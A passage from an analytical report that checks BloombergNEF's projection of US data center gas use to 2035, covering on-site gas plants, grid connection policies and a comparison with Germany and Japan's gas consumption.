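In Rhodium's baseline, data centers' electricity use nearly doubles between 2024 and 2030 and reaches 12% of US generation in 2035. In its high-demand case, the annual growth rate is 30% higher than in the baseline through 2030 (for example, 13% instead of 10%) and 25% higher through 2035. Data centers then use the equivalent of 14% of US generation in 2030 and 18% in 2035. BloombergNEF projects roughly comparable shares of electricity use: 12% in 2030, which is between Rhodium's two cases, and 20% in 2035, which is slightly above the high-demand case.

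The model uses three sets of cost assumptions. One favors clean power, with rapidly falling technology costs and fairly expensive fossil fuels. Another favors gas, with slower progress in clean technology and very cheap fuel. The third is in between. The model also includes tax credits, delays in connecting new plants to the grid, and the shortage of gas turbines.

Through 2030, higher demand barely changes what developers build, because they don't have time to respond. Instead, existing gas and coal plants run more and supply 55% to 85% of the additional electricity. Under baseline demand, new clean plants supply all the growth in US electricity use and replace much of the output of retiring coal plants. So the gas share depends partly on which data centers count as additional. All data centers draw on the same grid, but those in the baseline appear to run on new clean power, while those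 beyond it appear to run mostly on gas and coal.

By 2031–2035, developers have time to build, and costs matter much more. Under baseline demand, they add an average of 27 GW of solar and 12 GW of gas a year if costs favor clean power, but 2 GW of solar and 22 GW of gas if costs favor gas. The table shows how much more they add each year in the high-demand case.

| Cost assumptions | Extra gas | Extra solar | Extra wind | Gas share of the extra plants' electricity |
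|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor clean power | 4 GW | 30 GW | −0.5 GW | about 25% |
| In between | 7 GW | 4 GW | 4 GW | about 64% |
| Favor gas | 4 GW | 3 GW | 0.6 GW | about 71% |

The last column is a rough calculation, not a result from Rhodium. It assumes that gas plants run at 60% of capacity, solar at 25% and wind at 35%, and it leaves out extra output from existing plants. That omission matters most when costs favor gas, because new plants produce much less in total in that case, and existing gas and coal plants would have to supply the rest.

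Even so, compared with this range, BloombergNEF's 69% is reasonable if clean technology gets cheaper slowly or gas stays cheap, but high if solar and battery costs fall quickly. Rhodium also assumes normal market and policy conditions, and Carter and colleagues note that trade disruptions and the Trump administration's attempts to slow wind and solar development have made recent conditions far from normal. Those pressures would favor gas, while hyperscalers' promises to buy clean power would work against it. New nuclear plants hardly matter in any of the cases, with a change of less than half a gigawatt a year.

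### Record clean additions with a 69% gas share

BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (November 2026) forecasts record additions of clean power. Data center demand and tax credits are driving growth in solar, wind and storage, according to the article, while gas competes to supply the new demand. Kaufman and colleagues reported that the firm's October outlook forecasts 89 GW of clean additions in 2026 and even more in 2027.

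Gas can have a 69% share despite those additions partly because a gigawatt of clean capacity produces less electricity than a gigawatt of gas. Even if all 89 GW were solar, their average output would be only about 22 GW, and the actual total includes batteries, which don't generate electricity. According to Energy Connects' *AI to Prop Up Fossil Fuels and Slow Emissions Decline, BNEF Says*, BloombergNEF forecast in April 2025 that renewables and storage would provide more than half of the capacity that data centers need by 2035, but that fossil fuels would provide almost two-thirds of the additional electricity. The forecast appears to cover the whole world. The firm's reason was that data centers could help keep existing coal and gas plants open longer. When those plants run more, they supply more electricity without adding capacity.

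The difference in output can't be the whole explanation, though. If developers kept adding 89 GW a year for five years, and two-thirds of it was wind and solar with an average utilization of 28%, the new farms would produce about 83 GW on average. The 53.5 GW of net new gas capacity that BloombergNEF considers possible through 2030 would average 32 GW at 60% utilization.

Much of the clean power would probably be built even without data centers, because developers are hurrying to qualify for expiring tax credits and their wind and solar farms will also replace coal plants and serve homes, factories and electric cars. In a model comparison of the grid with and without data centers, only the clean plants built because of data centers' demand count toward their supply. Gas could therefore supply 69% of the electricity added for data centers while clean plants supplied most of the growth in the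 country's total generation.

The Energy Information Administration expects solar, wind and battery capacity to grow by about 83 GW by May 2027, while fossil fuel and nuclear capacity together shrinks by nearly 4.7 GW, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. But the gas projection runs eight years beyond that, and clean additions could slow once developers finish the projects that still qualify for tax credits, while more of the planned gas plants open. The American Clean Power Association, a trade group, says that buyers signed 27% fewer power purchase agreements in 2025 than the year before, a sign of less clean construction between 2028 and 2030. Contracts rose in the first half of 2026, which may make up for some of that decline.

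## Gas plants built at data centers

The 69% gas share covers only data centers that draw on the public grid. Developers also plan to build many gas plants at data centers. BloombergNEF forecasts 194 GW of US data centers and says these plants must play a significant role in reaching that total.

### What developers lose by waiting

A developer who wants grid power applies to a utility, whose engineers study whether the local lines and transformers can carry the extra load. The utility then builds whatever is missing. Together, the two steps take four to seven years in the busiest areas. AEP Ohio signed no new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025 while it studied how to serve about 30 GW of expected demand, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a review of on-site plants by Thomas, the head of the data company Cleanview.

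Duplicate and speculative requests lengthen the waits because engineers have to study those too. AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests in mid-2024, and 68% of them came from developers who did not control the land they wanted to build on, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the AI industry, published the article.

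Waiting for power is expensive because a data center earns nothing without it. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a company renting out AI chips takes in $10–12 million a year for each megawatt, so opening a 200 MW data center six months early would bring in an extra $1–1.2 billion. Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW in New Jersey. Thomas calculates that this comes to $11.6 million per megawatt per year, which is within that range.

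A gas plant for a 1 GW data center costs about $5 billion, according to another SemiAnalysis article, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). That equals five or six months of rental revenue. Holbrook and colleagues also argue that an AI developer could recover the cost in 20 days, because a gigawatt of chips can bring in $100 billion a year from customers who use its models. This assumes that the developer can sell all the computing at current prices. But even if recovering the cost takes five or six months, a developer facing a wait of several years has a strong reason to build.

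On-site power usually costs more than grid power. Developers accept the higher cost because the chips are worth far more than the power plant, and every month of delay postpones the return on the chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026).

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Large combined-cycle plants take so long to get and build that most developers choose smaller machines. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, usually 30 to 60 MW each. Piston engines work like car engines and mostly produce 3 to 20 MW each. Fuel cells strip hydrogen from methane and combine it with oxygen without burning the gas, producing electricity, water and carbon dioxide.

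| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for delivery | Installation | Heat rate (Btu/kWh) | Fuel cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | $1,700–2,000 | 12–36 months | 2–4 weeks | 9,000–11,000 | $36–44 |
| Piston engine | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks to 10 months | About 8,300 | $33 |
| Fuel cell | $3,000–4,000 | Under a year, with installation | Weeks | 6,000–7,000 | $24–28 |
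| Large combined-cycle plant | About $2,400 | 5 years or more | About 2 years | 6,500–7,000 | $26–28 |

Most of the costs and times are December 2025 figures from Pandey and colleagues. The waits for fuel cells and large turbines come from Goldman Sachs' *Climate Transition*. The heat rate for engines follows from a gas contract that Holbrook and colleagues describe, in which 150 million cubic feet a day can run about 750 MW of engines. The last column is each heat rate multiplied by a gas price of $3.97 per MMBtu.

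At the same gas price, BloombergNEF estimated running costs of $43.2 per megawatt-hour for engines and $21.5 for fuel cells, according to the website ZeroHedge. The engine figure is plausible, since it leaves about $10 for maintenance after fuel. The fuel cell figure looks too low. Even with no maintenance costs, it would require a heat rate of about 5,400, and owners have to replace the cells every five or six years. BloombergNEF may have assumed new cells at their most efficient, or the published figure may leave out some costs.

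Fuel cells probably cost more overall than engines, even though they burn less gas. They save about $7 of fuel per megawatt-hour but cost around $1,650 more per kilowatt to buy. If the owner recovers 8% of that extra cost each year and runs the cells at 85% utilization, the higher purchase price adds about $18 per megawatt-hour. Their main advantages are quick installation and low air pollution, which makes permits easier to get. Oracle switched from gas turbines to fuel cells in its plans for Project Jupiter, a data center campus in New Mexico.

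Efficiency has little influence on what developers buy. A 1 GW plant with a heat rate of 10,000 that runs all year spends about $100 million more on gas than one with a heat rate of 7,000. That is about 1% of the $10–12 billion a data center of that size could earn. Pandey and colleagues observe that the manufacturer with the earliest delivery date tends to win the order. Using Cleanview's data, Hausfather (2026) reports in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* that about 46% of off-grid data centers plan to use simple-cycle turbines and about 34% plan to use engines. Developers placing newer orders favor engines because fewer utilities compete for them.

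An off-grid data center also needs spare generators, because a combined-cycle plant is typically out of service 9% of the time, according to S&P Global (2026), while the US grid delivers power 99.93% of the time. For a 200 MW data center, Pandey and colleagues suggest 26 engines totaling 286 MW or nine turbines totaling 270 MW. Those capacities are 35% to 43% above the data center's peak demand, so announced plant capacity overstates how much power the data centers will use.

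Solar and wind farms have supplied very little of the on-site power. BloombergNEF explains in its November report that they need more land than gas plants and can't raise their output on demand. S&P Global estimated that powering a data center in Texas would cost $130 per megawatt-hour with solar panels and batteries and $61 with a combined-cycle gas plant. Off the grid, solar panels and batteries also make short circuits harder to detect. Circuit breakers need a surge of current to detect a short circuit, and the electronics that connect the panels and batteries supply a much smaller surge than a spinning generator does.

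Batteries are more often used alongside gas. At Colossus 1, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and these swings can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI added batteries to absorb them. BloombergNEF has counted 4.9 GW of planned batteries beside on-site fossil fuel plants, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries* (2026).

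### The plant at Abilene, Texas

The data center developer Crusoe is building a campus of about 1.2 GW in Abilene for Oracle and OpenAI. It ordered ten aeroderivative turbines in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025. By January 2026, it had completed a 360 MW plant with five aeroderivative turbines and five slightly larger industrial ones. Crusoe also applied on its own for permission to lay the gas pipeline to the site.

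OpenAI uses the campus to train AI models, which suits an on-site plant. If the power fails, engineers can restart a training run from its last saved point, whereas customers would notice at once if a model they were using went offline. A training site can therefore manage with fewer spare turbines. Crusoe also saved money by leaving out the diesel generators that most data centers keep for emergencies.

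At Pandey and colleagues' prices, the ten turbines would have cost roughly $0.6–0.7 billion. If 300 MW reaches the data center and the rest is spare, the chips could earn $250–300 million a month at the usual rental rate. The plant would cost about two or three months of that revenue.

The turbines are meant to become backup once the full grid connection is ready. The plant would burn about 0.09 Bcf/d if it ran at full output all year and almost nothing as backup. Its gas use in 2035 will therefore depend more on when Crusoe chooses to run it than on its size.

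### From 114 GW to 181 GW announced

BloombergNEF counts on-site gas plants using permits, news reports and company announcements. In March 2026 it found 2 GW operating at data centers worldwide and about 114 GW planned across 115 projects, according to Bloomberg. By November announced capacity had reached 181 GW, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). That total is nearly 60% higher than in March. BloombergNEF treats it as a sign of how large the trend could become, not as a forecast.

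Operating capacity has grown much more slowly. Thomas counted about 2 GW in the United States in mid-2026, three-quarters of it at xAI's two Colossus sites, and expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of the year. His full list covers 59 data centers with about 90 GW of planned generation. Developers had permits for 36% of that capacity, and another 60% had only been announced or was in early planning.

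BloombergNEF counted about 7.5 GW under construction in March, but Thomas lists only 1.1 GW, probably because his figure covers work on the power plants themselves. In his review, data centers under construction that plan to use on-site power account for about 7.8 GW, close to BloombergNEF's number.

Equipment orders are better evidence than announcements because buyers have committed money. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026.

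### Why BloombergNEF calls for 48 GW

BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centers in one year. If that rate doesn't rise, developers will need to build 48 GW of on-site gas plants by 2035 to reach the 194 GW in BloombergNEF's base case.

The firm's summary doesn't show how it calculated the 48 GW, but subtraction gives the same figure apart from rounding. Growing from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 194 GW means adding 147 GW. Ten years of connections at 10 GW a year cover 100 GW of that, leaving 47 GW.

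The result depends heavily on the connection rate, because each additional gigawatt connected per year reduces the need for on-site power by 10 GW over the decade.

| New grid connections per year | Total over ten years | Left for on-site plants |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 GW | 71 GW | 76 GW |
| 10 GW | 100 GW | 47 GW |
| 13 GW | 130 GW | 17 GW |

The 7.1 GW in the first row comes from press coverage of the same forecast. Tom's Hardware reported in July that this was the most data center capacity the grid had ever connected in a year, and that connecting the same amount every year would leave a 19 GW shortfall in 2035, even counting on-site gas.

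The 19 GW and 48 GW figures can both be right. Closing the gap completely would take 48 GW of on-site gas, while 19 GW is the shortfall that would remain after developers had built some on-site plants. At 7.1 GW a year, the grid would fall 76 GW short, so a remaining shortfall of 19 GW implies that on-site plants would supply about 57 GW.

The two records are harder to reconcile, and neither account explains the difference. BloombergNEF may have revised its estimate, or the smaller number may be average use instead of capacity, since 10 GW of data centers running at 71% utilization would draw 7.1 GW. In that case the 57 GW would be wrong too, because it mixes average use with capacity. The 10 GW figure is better because it comes from BloombergNEF's own summary, but it may still be too low. 451 Research estimates that grid supply to data centers grew by 13 GW in 2025 (the last row), although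 that count includes cryptocurrency mines.

The subtraction also matches each gigawatt of data center with one gigawatt of gas plant. If the plants need as many spares as Pandey and colleagues suggest, developers would have to build 65 to 69 GW of gas plants to serve 48 GW of data centers. The spares would raise the cost but barely increase gas use.

Enough projects have been announced to reach 48 GW. In July, BloombergNEF counted 124 GW of announced on-site gas capacity. It found target opening dates for 56% of that, or about 69 GW, and called 50 GW of the rest speculative. To reach 48 GW, developers would have to finish about 70% of the capacity that has a target date, or nearly all of it if they also need spare capacity.

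On-site plants supplying 48 GW would cover about a third of the growth in BloombergNEF's base case. SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. If that is right, data centers could burn more gas than BloombergNEF projects for the same total capacity, because most on-site plants run entirely on gas and are less efficient than large plants on the grid.

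### Why temporary plants may keep running

In a November report commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, BloombergNEF warned that bridge plants, which power data centers until they connect to the grid, may keep running afterward. Musfika Mishi, an associate at BloombergNEF, called this risk "fossil fuel lock-in" in MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Suppose a bridge plant's engines cost $43 per megawatt-hour to run and the utility charges $70. The owner has already paid for the engines, so leaving them on saves $27 on every megawatt-hour. For a 300 MW data center, that is about $70 million a year.

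A utility's pricing can reverse the result. If $40 of the $70 pays for the connection and the owner owes it regardless, using grid power adds only $30 per megawatt-hour to the owner's costs, and the owner should switch the engines off. AEP Ohio's 2025 tariff already imposes this kind of charge, requiring data centers to pay for 12 years for at least 85% of the capacity they request, whether or not they use it.

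Contracts can also keep a plant running. The energy company Williams is building a 350 MW plant for Meta's data center in Bowling Green, Ohio, under a ten-year agreement. The plant should open in summer 2027, so the agreement could last beyond 2035, although Thomas expects Meta to connect the site to the grid eventually. In El Paso, Texas, a 366 MW plant will serve only Meta for its first five years. The local utility will then probably ask to connect the plant to the public grid, where it could keep burning gas for other customers.

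Owners can also keep a plant as backup supply in place of diesel generators, as xAI has done at Colossus 1. They can sell or move small turbines too, though a turbine moved to another data center continues to burn gas there. BloombergNEF's warning is reasonable, but it is based more on economic reasoning than on experience, because developers announced more than 90% of the capacity on Thomas's list in 2025 or later and few owners have had to choose yet.

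### Policies to speed up grid connections

BloombergNEF sees faster grid connections as the best way to limit on-site gas. *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers*, from the energy research group RMI, makes the same argument (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026). BloombergNEF reviewed connection policies in 17 markets and found most of them too new to judge.

The policies with the best evidence make applicants put money at risk through fees, deposits or minimum bills. BloombergNEF's main example is the AEP Ohio tariff, which cut connection requests to the utility by more than half. But this drop doesn't prove that the remaining applicants connect sooner. Thomas names the tariff as one reason developers in Ohio build their own plants, along with a 2025 state law that lets regulators approve such plants in 45 days. The tariff may therefore have moved some demand from the grid to on-site gas.

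Utilities can also require that a project reach a certain stage before it applies. Such maturity rules are simple and place little burden on serious developers. Requiring developers to control the land would have removed more than 20 GW of AEP Ohio's requests in 2024. But BloombergNEF found very little evidence that strict rules speed up connections. It also found no results yet from Batch Zero, a Texas program that studies many requests together instead of one at a time.

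Flexible connections address the lack of grid capacity more directly. The data center agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain, so the utility can connect it before building all the equipment needed to meet peak demand. BloombergNEF says this can speed up connections. Texas regulators have approved a related arrangement for a 760 MW data center paired with an existing 1,099 MW gas plant. The grid operator can order the data center to cut its use or switch to backup power, and the plant must then return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

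"Bring your own generation" rules can also speed up connections. But in many US regions a new gas plant can satisfy these rules, which only moves the gas use from the data center to the grid. Ireland's rules are also likely to encourage gas plants, but data centers there must match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy.

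## Checking the total and the comparison with Germany and Japan

Enough of the inputs behind BloombergNEF's 15 Bcf/d figure are public to attempt the calculation independently and compare the result with how much gas Germany and Japan burn.

### Converting electricity into gas

Rounding the energy in a cubic foot of gas to 1,000 Btu is good enough for a single plant, but it overstates gas use by nearly 4%, which matters when two totals are within 10% of each other. A more exact conversion uses 1,037 Btu:

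gas in cubic feet per day = average output in kilowatts × 24 hours × heat rate ÷ 1,037

At a heat rate of 7,000 Btu/kWh, a plant running continuously at 1 GW burns 0.162 Bcf/d, so 15 Bcf/d would fuel about 93 GW of such plants. They would produce about 810 TWh a year, close to a fifth of the electricity the United States uses now.

| Type of plant | Heat rate (Btu/kWh) | Gas for 1 GW of continuous output | Output from 15 Bcf/d | Output from 18 Bcf/d |
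|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient combined-cycle | 6,500 | 0.150 Bcf/d | 100 GW | 120 GW |
| Ordinary combined-cycle | 7,000 | 0.162 Bcf/d | 93 GW | 111 GW |
| Mix of new and old plants | 8,000 | 0.185 Bcf/d | 81 GW | 97 GW |
| Simple-cycle | 10,000 | 0.231 Bcf/d | 65 GW | 78 GW |

These are average outputs. At 60% utilization, it would take about 154 GW of ordinary combined-cycle plants to produce 93 GW.

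### Rebuilding the projection

The reconstruction rests on these assumptions:

- Data centers' share of US electricity rises from 5.9% now to 20% in 2035, as Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* reports.
- The country used about 4,200 TWh in 2025 and will use 5,250 TWh in 2035, the total implied by Heatmap's average draw of 120 GW. This requires growth of 2.3% a year, slightly more than the IEA expects through 2030.
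- Gas plants supply 69% of the additional electricity.
- The grid loses about 5% of the electricity on the way, so plants have to generate 5% more than data centers draw.
- The heat rate is between 7,000 and 9,000, with 8,000 as the central value, because some of the electricity will come from older or simple-cycle plants.

Data centers' average use then rises from 28 GW to 120 GW. Gas plants have to generate 69% of the additional 92 GW, or 66 GW including losses. At a heat rate of 8,000 Btu/kWh, they burn 12.3 Bcf/d, about a fifth less than BloombergNEF's figure.

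That result assumes all the electricity comes from the grid. Including on-site plants raises it slightly. The midpoint of Oil & Gas Watch's range for on-site gas use is 3.15 Bcf/d, enough to generate about 15 GW continuously at a heat rate of 9,000 Btu/kWh. The grid then has to supply 77 GW of the growth instead of 92 GW, and the total comes to 13.4 Bcf/d.

The same method works better on the previous forecast. In December 2025, BloombergNEF expected capacity to grow from 40 to 106 GW (Gülen, 2025, *Data center power demand to triple by 2035*). It assumed that utilization would rise from 59% to 69% by 2035, so average use would have grown by about 50 GW. Without on-site plants, the method gives 6.6 Bcf/d, compared with BloombergNEF's figure of 6.9 Bcf/d.

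So something other than the method probably explains most of the September shortfall, and utilization is a good candidate. An average draw of 120 GW is 62% of the 194 GW forecast. If BloombergNEF's gas analysts kept the 69% utilization rate from December, the average draw in 2035 would be 134 GW, and the reconstruction would come much closer to 15 Bcf/d.

| Average use in 2035 | On-site plants | Heat rate 7,000 | Heat rate 8,000 | Heat rate 9,000 |
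|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 GW | Left out | 10.8 Bcf/d | 12.3 Bcf/d | 13.8 Bcf/d |
| 120 GW | Included | 12.1 Bcf/d | 13.4 Bcf/d | 14.7 Bcf/d |
| 134 GW | Left out | 12.4 Bcf/d | 14.2 Bcf/d | 15.9 Bcf/d |
| 134 GW | Included | 13.8 Bcf/d | 15.3 Bcf/d | 16.8 Bcf/d |

The heat rates in the columns are for plants on the grid. Under the 134 GW explanation, data centers would use about 22% of US electricity, not 20%, which counts against that explanation.

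BloombergNEF may also have raised its electricity forecast between July and September. In July it expected data centers worldwide to use up to 1,935 TWh in 2035, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). By November the forecast was 2,354 TWh, 22% higher. If the forecast for US use rose by the same proportion, it would average 146 GW, which gives 15.8 Bcf/d of gas without any on-site plants. This is a guess, because the firm has not published a new US figure.

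At the central heat rate, including on-site gas brings the estimate closer to 15 Bcf/d, whether average use is 120 or 134 GW. This slightly supports ServerNews's broader wording, under which the 15 Bcf/d already includes on-site plants. The evidence is weak because on-site plants change the estimate by only about 1 Bcf/d, less than the choice of heat rate does.

Reaching 18 Bcf/d, with 15 from the grid and 3 on site, is much harder. At a heat rate of 8,000 Btu/kWh, the grid would have to supply data centers with another 112 GW. Adding the on-site plants and present use brings the average to about 155 GW in 2035. That would be 80% of the capacity forecast. Data centers can run that steadily, and the Enverus rule of thumb implies about 83%. But 155 GW would also be about a quarter of US electricity, which conflicts with BloombergNEF's own 20% share.

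The Tom's Hardware article treats 15 Bcf/d as total use in 2035, which also fits the inputs. If gas supplied 69% of all 120 GW, at a heat rate of 7,500 Btu/kWh, total use would be 15.1 Bcf/d. But the same calculation gives 9.2 Bcf/d for the December forecast, a third more than the published 6.9. Both published figures fit reasonably well if they measure growth in gas use instead.

### The gas for on-site plants looks low

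At a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh, the reported 2.9–3.4 Bcf/d would produce about 18 to 21 GW continuously. Few on-site plants are that efficient. At 9,000, which is closer to the heat rate of the plants developers are buying, the same gas would produce 14 to 16 GW.

BloombergNEF says its capacity forecast may require 48 GW of on-site plants. At full use, these would need 7.8 Bcf/d of gas at the lower heat rate and 10 Bcf/d at the higher one. Even at 62% utilization and a heat rate of 9,000, they would need 6.2 Bcf/d, about twice the reported amount.

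At 62% utilization, the reported gas would supply 22 to 26 GW of plants, well below 48 GW. This is possibly because BloombergNEF expects grid connections to speed up, so that developers won't need all 48 GW.

BloombergNEF expects most data centers to have grid connections by 2035, according to Latitude Media, so many bridge plants would be used only as backup by then. Technical problems may also reduce output. BloombergNEF noted reports of performance problems at Abilene and Colossus 1 after they started up.

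The on-site figure is much smaller than the amount of gas developers' plans would require. The emissions estimate in Fortune covers 126 GW of planned plants and assumes the fuel use of a typical simple-cycle generator. At a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh and the article's 60% to 100% utilization, those plants would burn 17 to 29 Bcf/d, at least as much as the whole projection, though developers probably won't build all of them.

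An error in the on-site figure would have a fairly small effect on the total, because on-site plants replace grid electricity, much of which is also generated from gas. Moving 1 GW of average use from the grid to an on-site plant raises total gas use by about 0.07 Bcf/d. If all 48 GW ran at 62% utilization, on-site gas use would nearly double, but the total in the reconstruction based on 120 GW would rise only from 13.4 to 14.5 Bcf/d.

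### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the 12.3 Bcf/d result and changes one input at a time. The range for electricity growth comes from CERA's slow and fast cases, and the range for the gas share from the rough calculation based on Rhodium Group's cost cases.

| Input | Central value | Range tested | Resulting gas growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in data centers' electricity use | 800 TWh | 300–900 TWh | 4.6–13.8 Bcf/d |
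| Gas share of the additional electricity | 69% | 25–71% | 4.5–12.7 Bcf/d |
| Heat rate | 8,000 | 6,500–10,000 | 10.0–15.4 Bcf/d |
| Present electricity use | 248 TWh | 210–310 TWh | 11.4–12.9 Bcf/d |

Growth in electricity use affects the total most, followed closely by the gas share. The low end of the gas share range deserves less weight because it covers only new plants and assumes that clean power gets cheap quickly.

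Gas growth is more sensitive to electricity use in 2035 than to the gas share or the heat rate. Raising either of those by 10% raises gas growth by 10%, but raising average electricity use in 2035 by 10%, from 120 to 132 GW, raises it by 13%, because present use stays the same and all of the extra demand counts as growth.

Most of these ranges extend further below 12.3 Bcf/d than above it. Reaching 15 Bcf/d requires higher utilization, less efficient plants or a larger gas share than the central assumptions include. That doesn't prove 15 Bcf/d is too high, because the ranges used in these tests could be wrong, and forecasters have mostly underestimated data center demand recently.

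### How much gas Germany and Japan use

The standard source for comparing countries is the *Statistical Review of World Energy*, published every year by the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry. According to the 2026 edition, Germany used 78.5 billion cubic meters of gas in 2025.

Converting this to US units means accounting for differences in the energy content of gas. The Energy Institute adjusts every country's figure to gas with 40 megajoules per cubic meter, while US gas, at 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, has about 38.6. Ten billion of the institute's cubic meters a year therefore contain about as much energy as 1 Bcf/d of US gas. As a check, this conversion puts the institute's US total for 2025 at 91.5 Bcf/d, close to the 91.8 Bcf/d that the Energy Information Administration expected.

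| Country | Gas use in 2025 (billion cubic meters) | Equivalent in US gas |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 913.4 | 91.5 Bcf/d |
| Russia | 480.0 | 48.1 Bcf/d |
| China | 441.9 | 44.3 Bcf/d |
| Iran | 256.3 | 25.7 Bcf/d |
| Saudi Arabia | 133.8 | 13.4 Bcf/d |
| Canada | 132.3 | 13.3 Bcf/d |
| Mexico | 99.7 | 10.0 Bcf/d |
| Japan (2024) | 90.9 | 9.1 Bcf/d |
| Germany | 78.5 | 7.9 Bcf/d |

The China figure comes from Rigzone's *Which Countries Produce and Consume the Most Natural Gas?* (2026), which draws on the same edition. The Japan figure comes from the 2025 edition, as quoted by Planète Énergies, an educational website created by the oil company TotalEnergies.

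German sources agree closely on the country's gas use. The federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, counted 864 TWh of gas in 2025, or 7.8 Bcf/d (*The gas market in 2025*, 2026). (TWh here measures the heat in the gas, not the electricity that plants could make from it.) The industry association BDEW made a preliminary estimate of 875 TWh, or 7.9 Bcf/d, presented by Schenke (2025).

Germany's gas use fell from 91.7 billion cubic meters in 2021 to 72.8 in 2023, a drop of 21%. Russia cut its deliveries after invading Ukraine, prices soared, and factories and households burned less. Use then rose for two years. The regulator puts the 2025 increase at 2.2%, BDEW's *Die Energieversorgung 2025* (2026) at 2.8%, and the Energy Institute at 3.9%. Weather accounts for some of the yearly changes, because homes and small businesses use 40% of the gas and burn more of it in cold months.

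Japan's gas use is falling slowly. It peaked after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when gas plants made up for reactors that had shut down. Since then, utilities have restarted some of the reactors, solar power has grown, and the population has shrunk. Gas use fell another 1% in 2024.

Germany and Japan may both use less gas in 2026. A crisis in the Strait of Hormuz has held back around 20% of the world's LNG supply, and global gas demand should fall slightly as a result, according to Down To Earth's *Global gas demand hits record 4,202 bcm in 2025* (2026). Japan is more exposed because it imports nearly all of its gas as LNG, while only about a tenth of Germany's gas imports arrived through its own LNG terminals in 2025.

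### Whether data centers would use more

Together, Germany and Japan use about 17.0 Bcf/d. A fair comparison also has to count the gas that US data centers burn already.

If data centers use 5.9% of US electricity and gas generates 40% of it, they account for 1.9 to 2.2 Bcf/d of gas. The 40% is the share that Godsil (2026), writing on behalf of the gas industry, gives for 2026. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, puts data center use at the equivalent of 7% of US generation in 2025, which would raise the result to about 2.7 Bcf/d. S&P Global reports 64.4 GW of grid supply, which gives about 3.0 Bcf/d if the number describes capacity and data centers use 59% of it on average.

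| What the projection measures | US data centers in 2035 | Compared with Germany and Japan now |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Bcf/d of growth, without present use | 15 Bcf/d | 12% less |
| 15 Bcf/d of growth, with present use | 17–18 Bcf/d | Equal to 6% more |
| The press total of about 18 Bcf/d | 17.9–18.4 Bcf/d | 5–8% more |
| The press total, with present use | 20–21 Bcf/d | 17–26% more |

The headline is correct if it refers to the press total, but not if it refers only to BloombergNEF's 15 Bcf/d of growth. The most defensible reading adds present use to that growth, which gives a total nearly equal to Germany and Japan's combined use, so "about as much as" would be more accurate than "more than". The margin is also small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast, since raising the heat rate from 7,000 to 8,000 Btu/kWh increases the reconstructed estimate by about 1.5 Bcf/d.

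Using Japan's 2024 figure makes little difference to the comparison, because Japanese demand would have had to rise by about 10% in 2025 for the two countries' combined demand to exceed the press total.

The other popular claim, that only the United States, Russia, China and Iran use more gas, holds under every reading. At 15 Bcf/d, data centers would burn 12% more than Saudi Arabia, the next-largest consumer. Even at 21 Bcf/d, they would burn much less than Iran.

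The ranking could change by 2035. Saudi Arabia's gas use has grown by 3% a year since 2015. At that rate, the country would burn 18 Bcf/d in 2035 and might well rank ahead of US data centers. Canada's use has grown by 1.8% a year and would reach nearly 16 Bcf/d.

Gas use in Germany and Japan could instead fall. If their combined use fell by 1% a year, it would be about 15.4 Bcf/d in 2035, and data centers would exceed it on most readings. Germany's government wants a clear reduction through renewable power, electric heating and better efficiency, but has set no date for halving gas use, according to a reply published by the Bundestag, the German parliament. Germany used slightly more gas in 2025 than in 2015, which gives little sign of a steady decline.

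### What the comparison leaves out

Unlike data centers, Germany uses gas to heat homes, and its factories use it for heat and as a raw material for chemicals. German demand rises in winter and falls in summer, while data centers draw nearly the same power all year. Two users with the same annual total can therefore need very different amounts of pipeline and storage capacity.

Germany and Japan are also unusual yardsticks because they use little gas for their size. They have large economies and about 207 million people between them, but they import nearly all of their gas, which makes it expensive. The United States produces its own and burns more than five times as much as the two countries together, so an amount that would supply both of them is less extraordinary in the US market.

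The share of US gas use puts the projection in better proportion. Data centers now account for roughly 2% to 3% of it. With 15 Bcf/d of growth and no change in other uses, their share would reach about 16% in 2035. Their share of the gas burned by power plants would rise even more, from about 6% to nearly a third, based on the total of 54 Bcf/d that ServerNews gives for the power sector in 2035. (This assumes that the sector's total includes all of the 15 Bcf/d.)

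US gas use rose by 170 billion cubic meters, or about 17 Bcf/d, between 2015 and 2025, according to the Energy Institute. That is almost exactly what Germany and Japan burn together. The US has therefore absorbed an increase of this size in ten years before, but that increase came from the whole economy. BloombergNEF expects data centers alone to add nearly as much in the next ten years.

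## How other forecasts of data center gas use differ

Most other forecasters expect data centers to add much less gas demand than BloombergNEF's 15 Bcf/d. Part of the gap arises because many of the lower forecasts stop at 2030. Those that run to 2035 are lower mainly because they are based on lower estimates of data centers' electricity use.

### Forecasts for 2030

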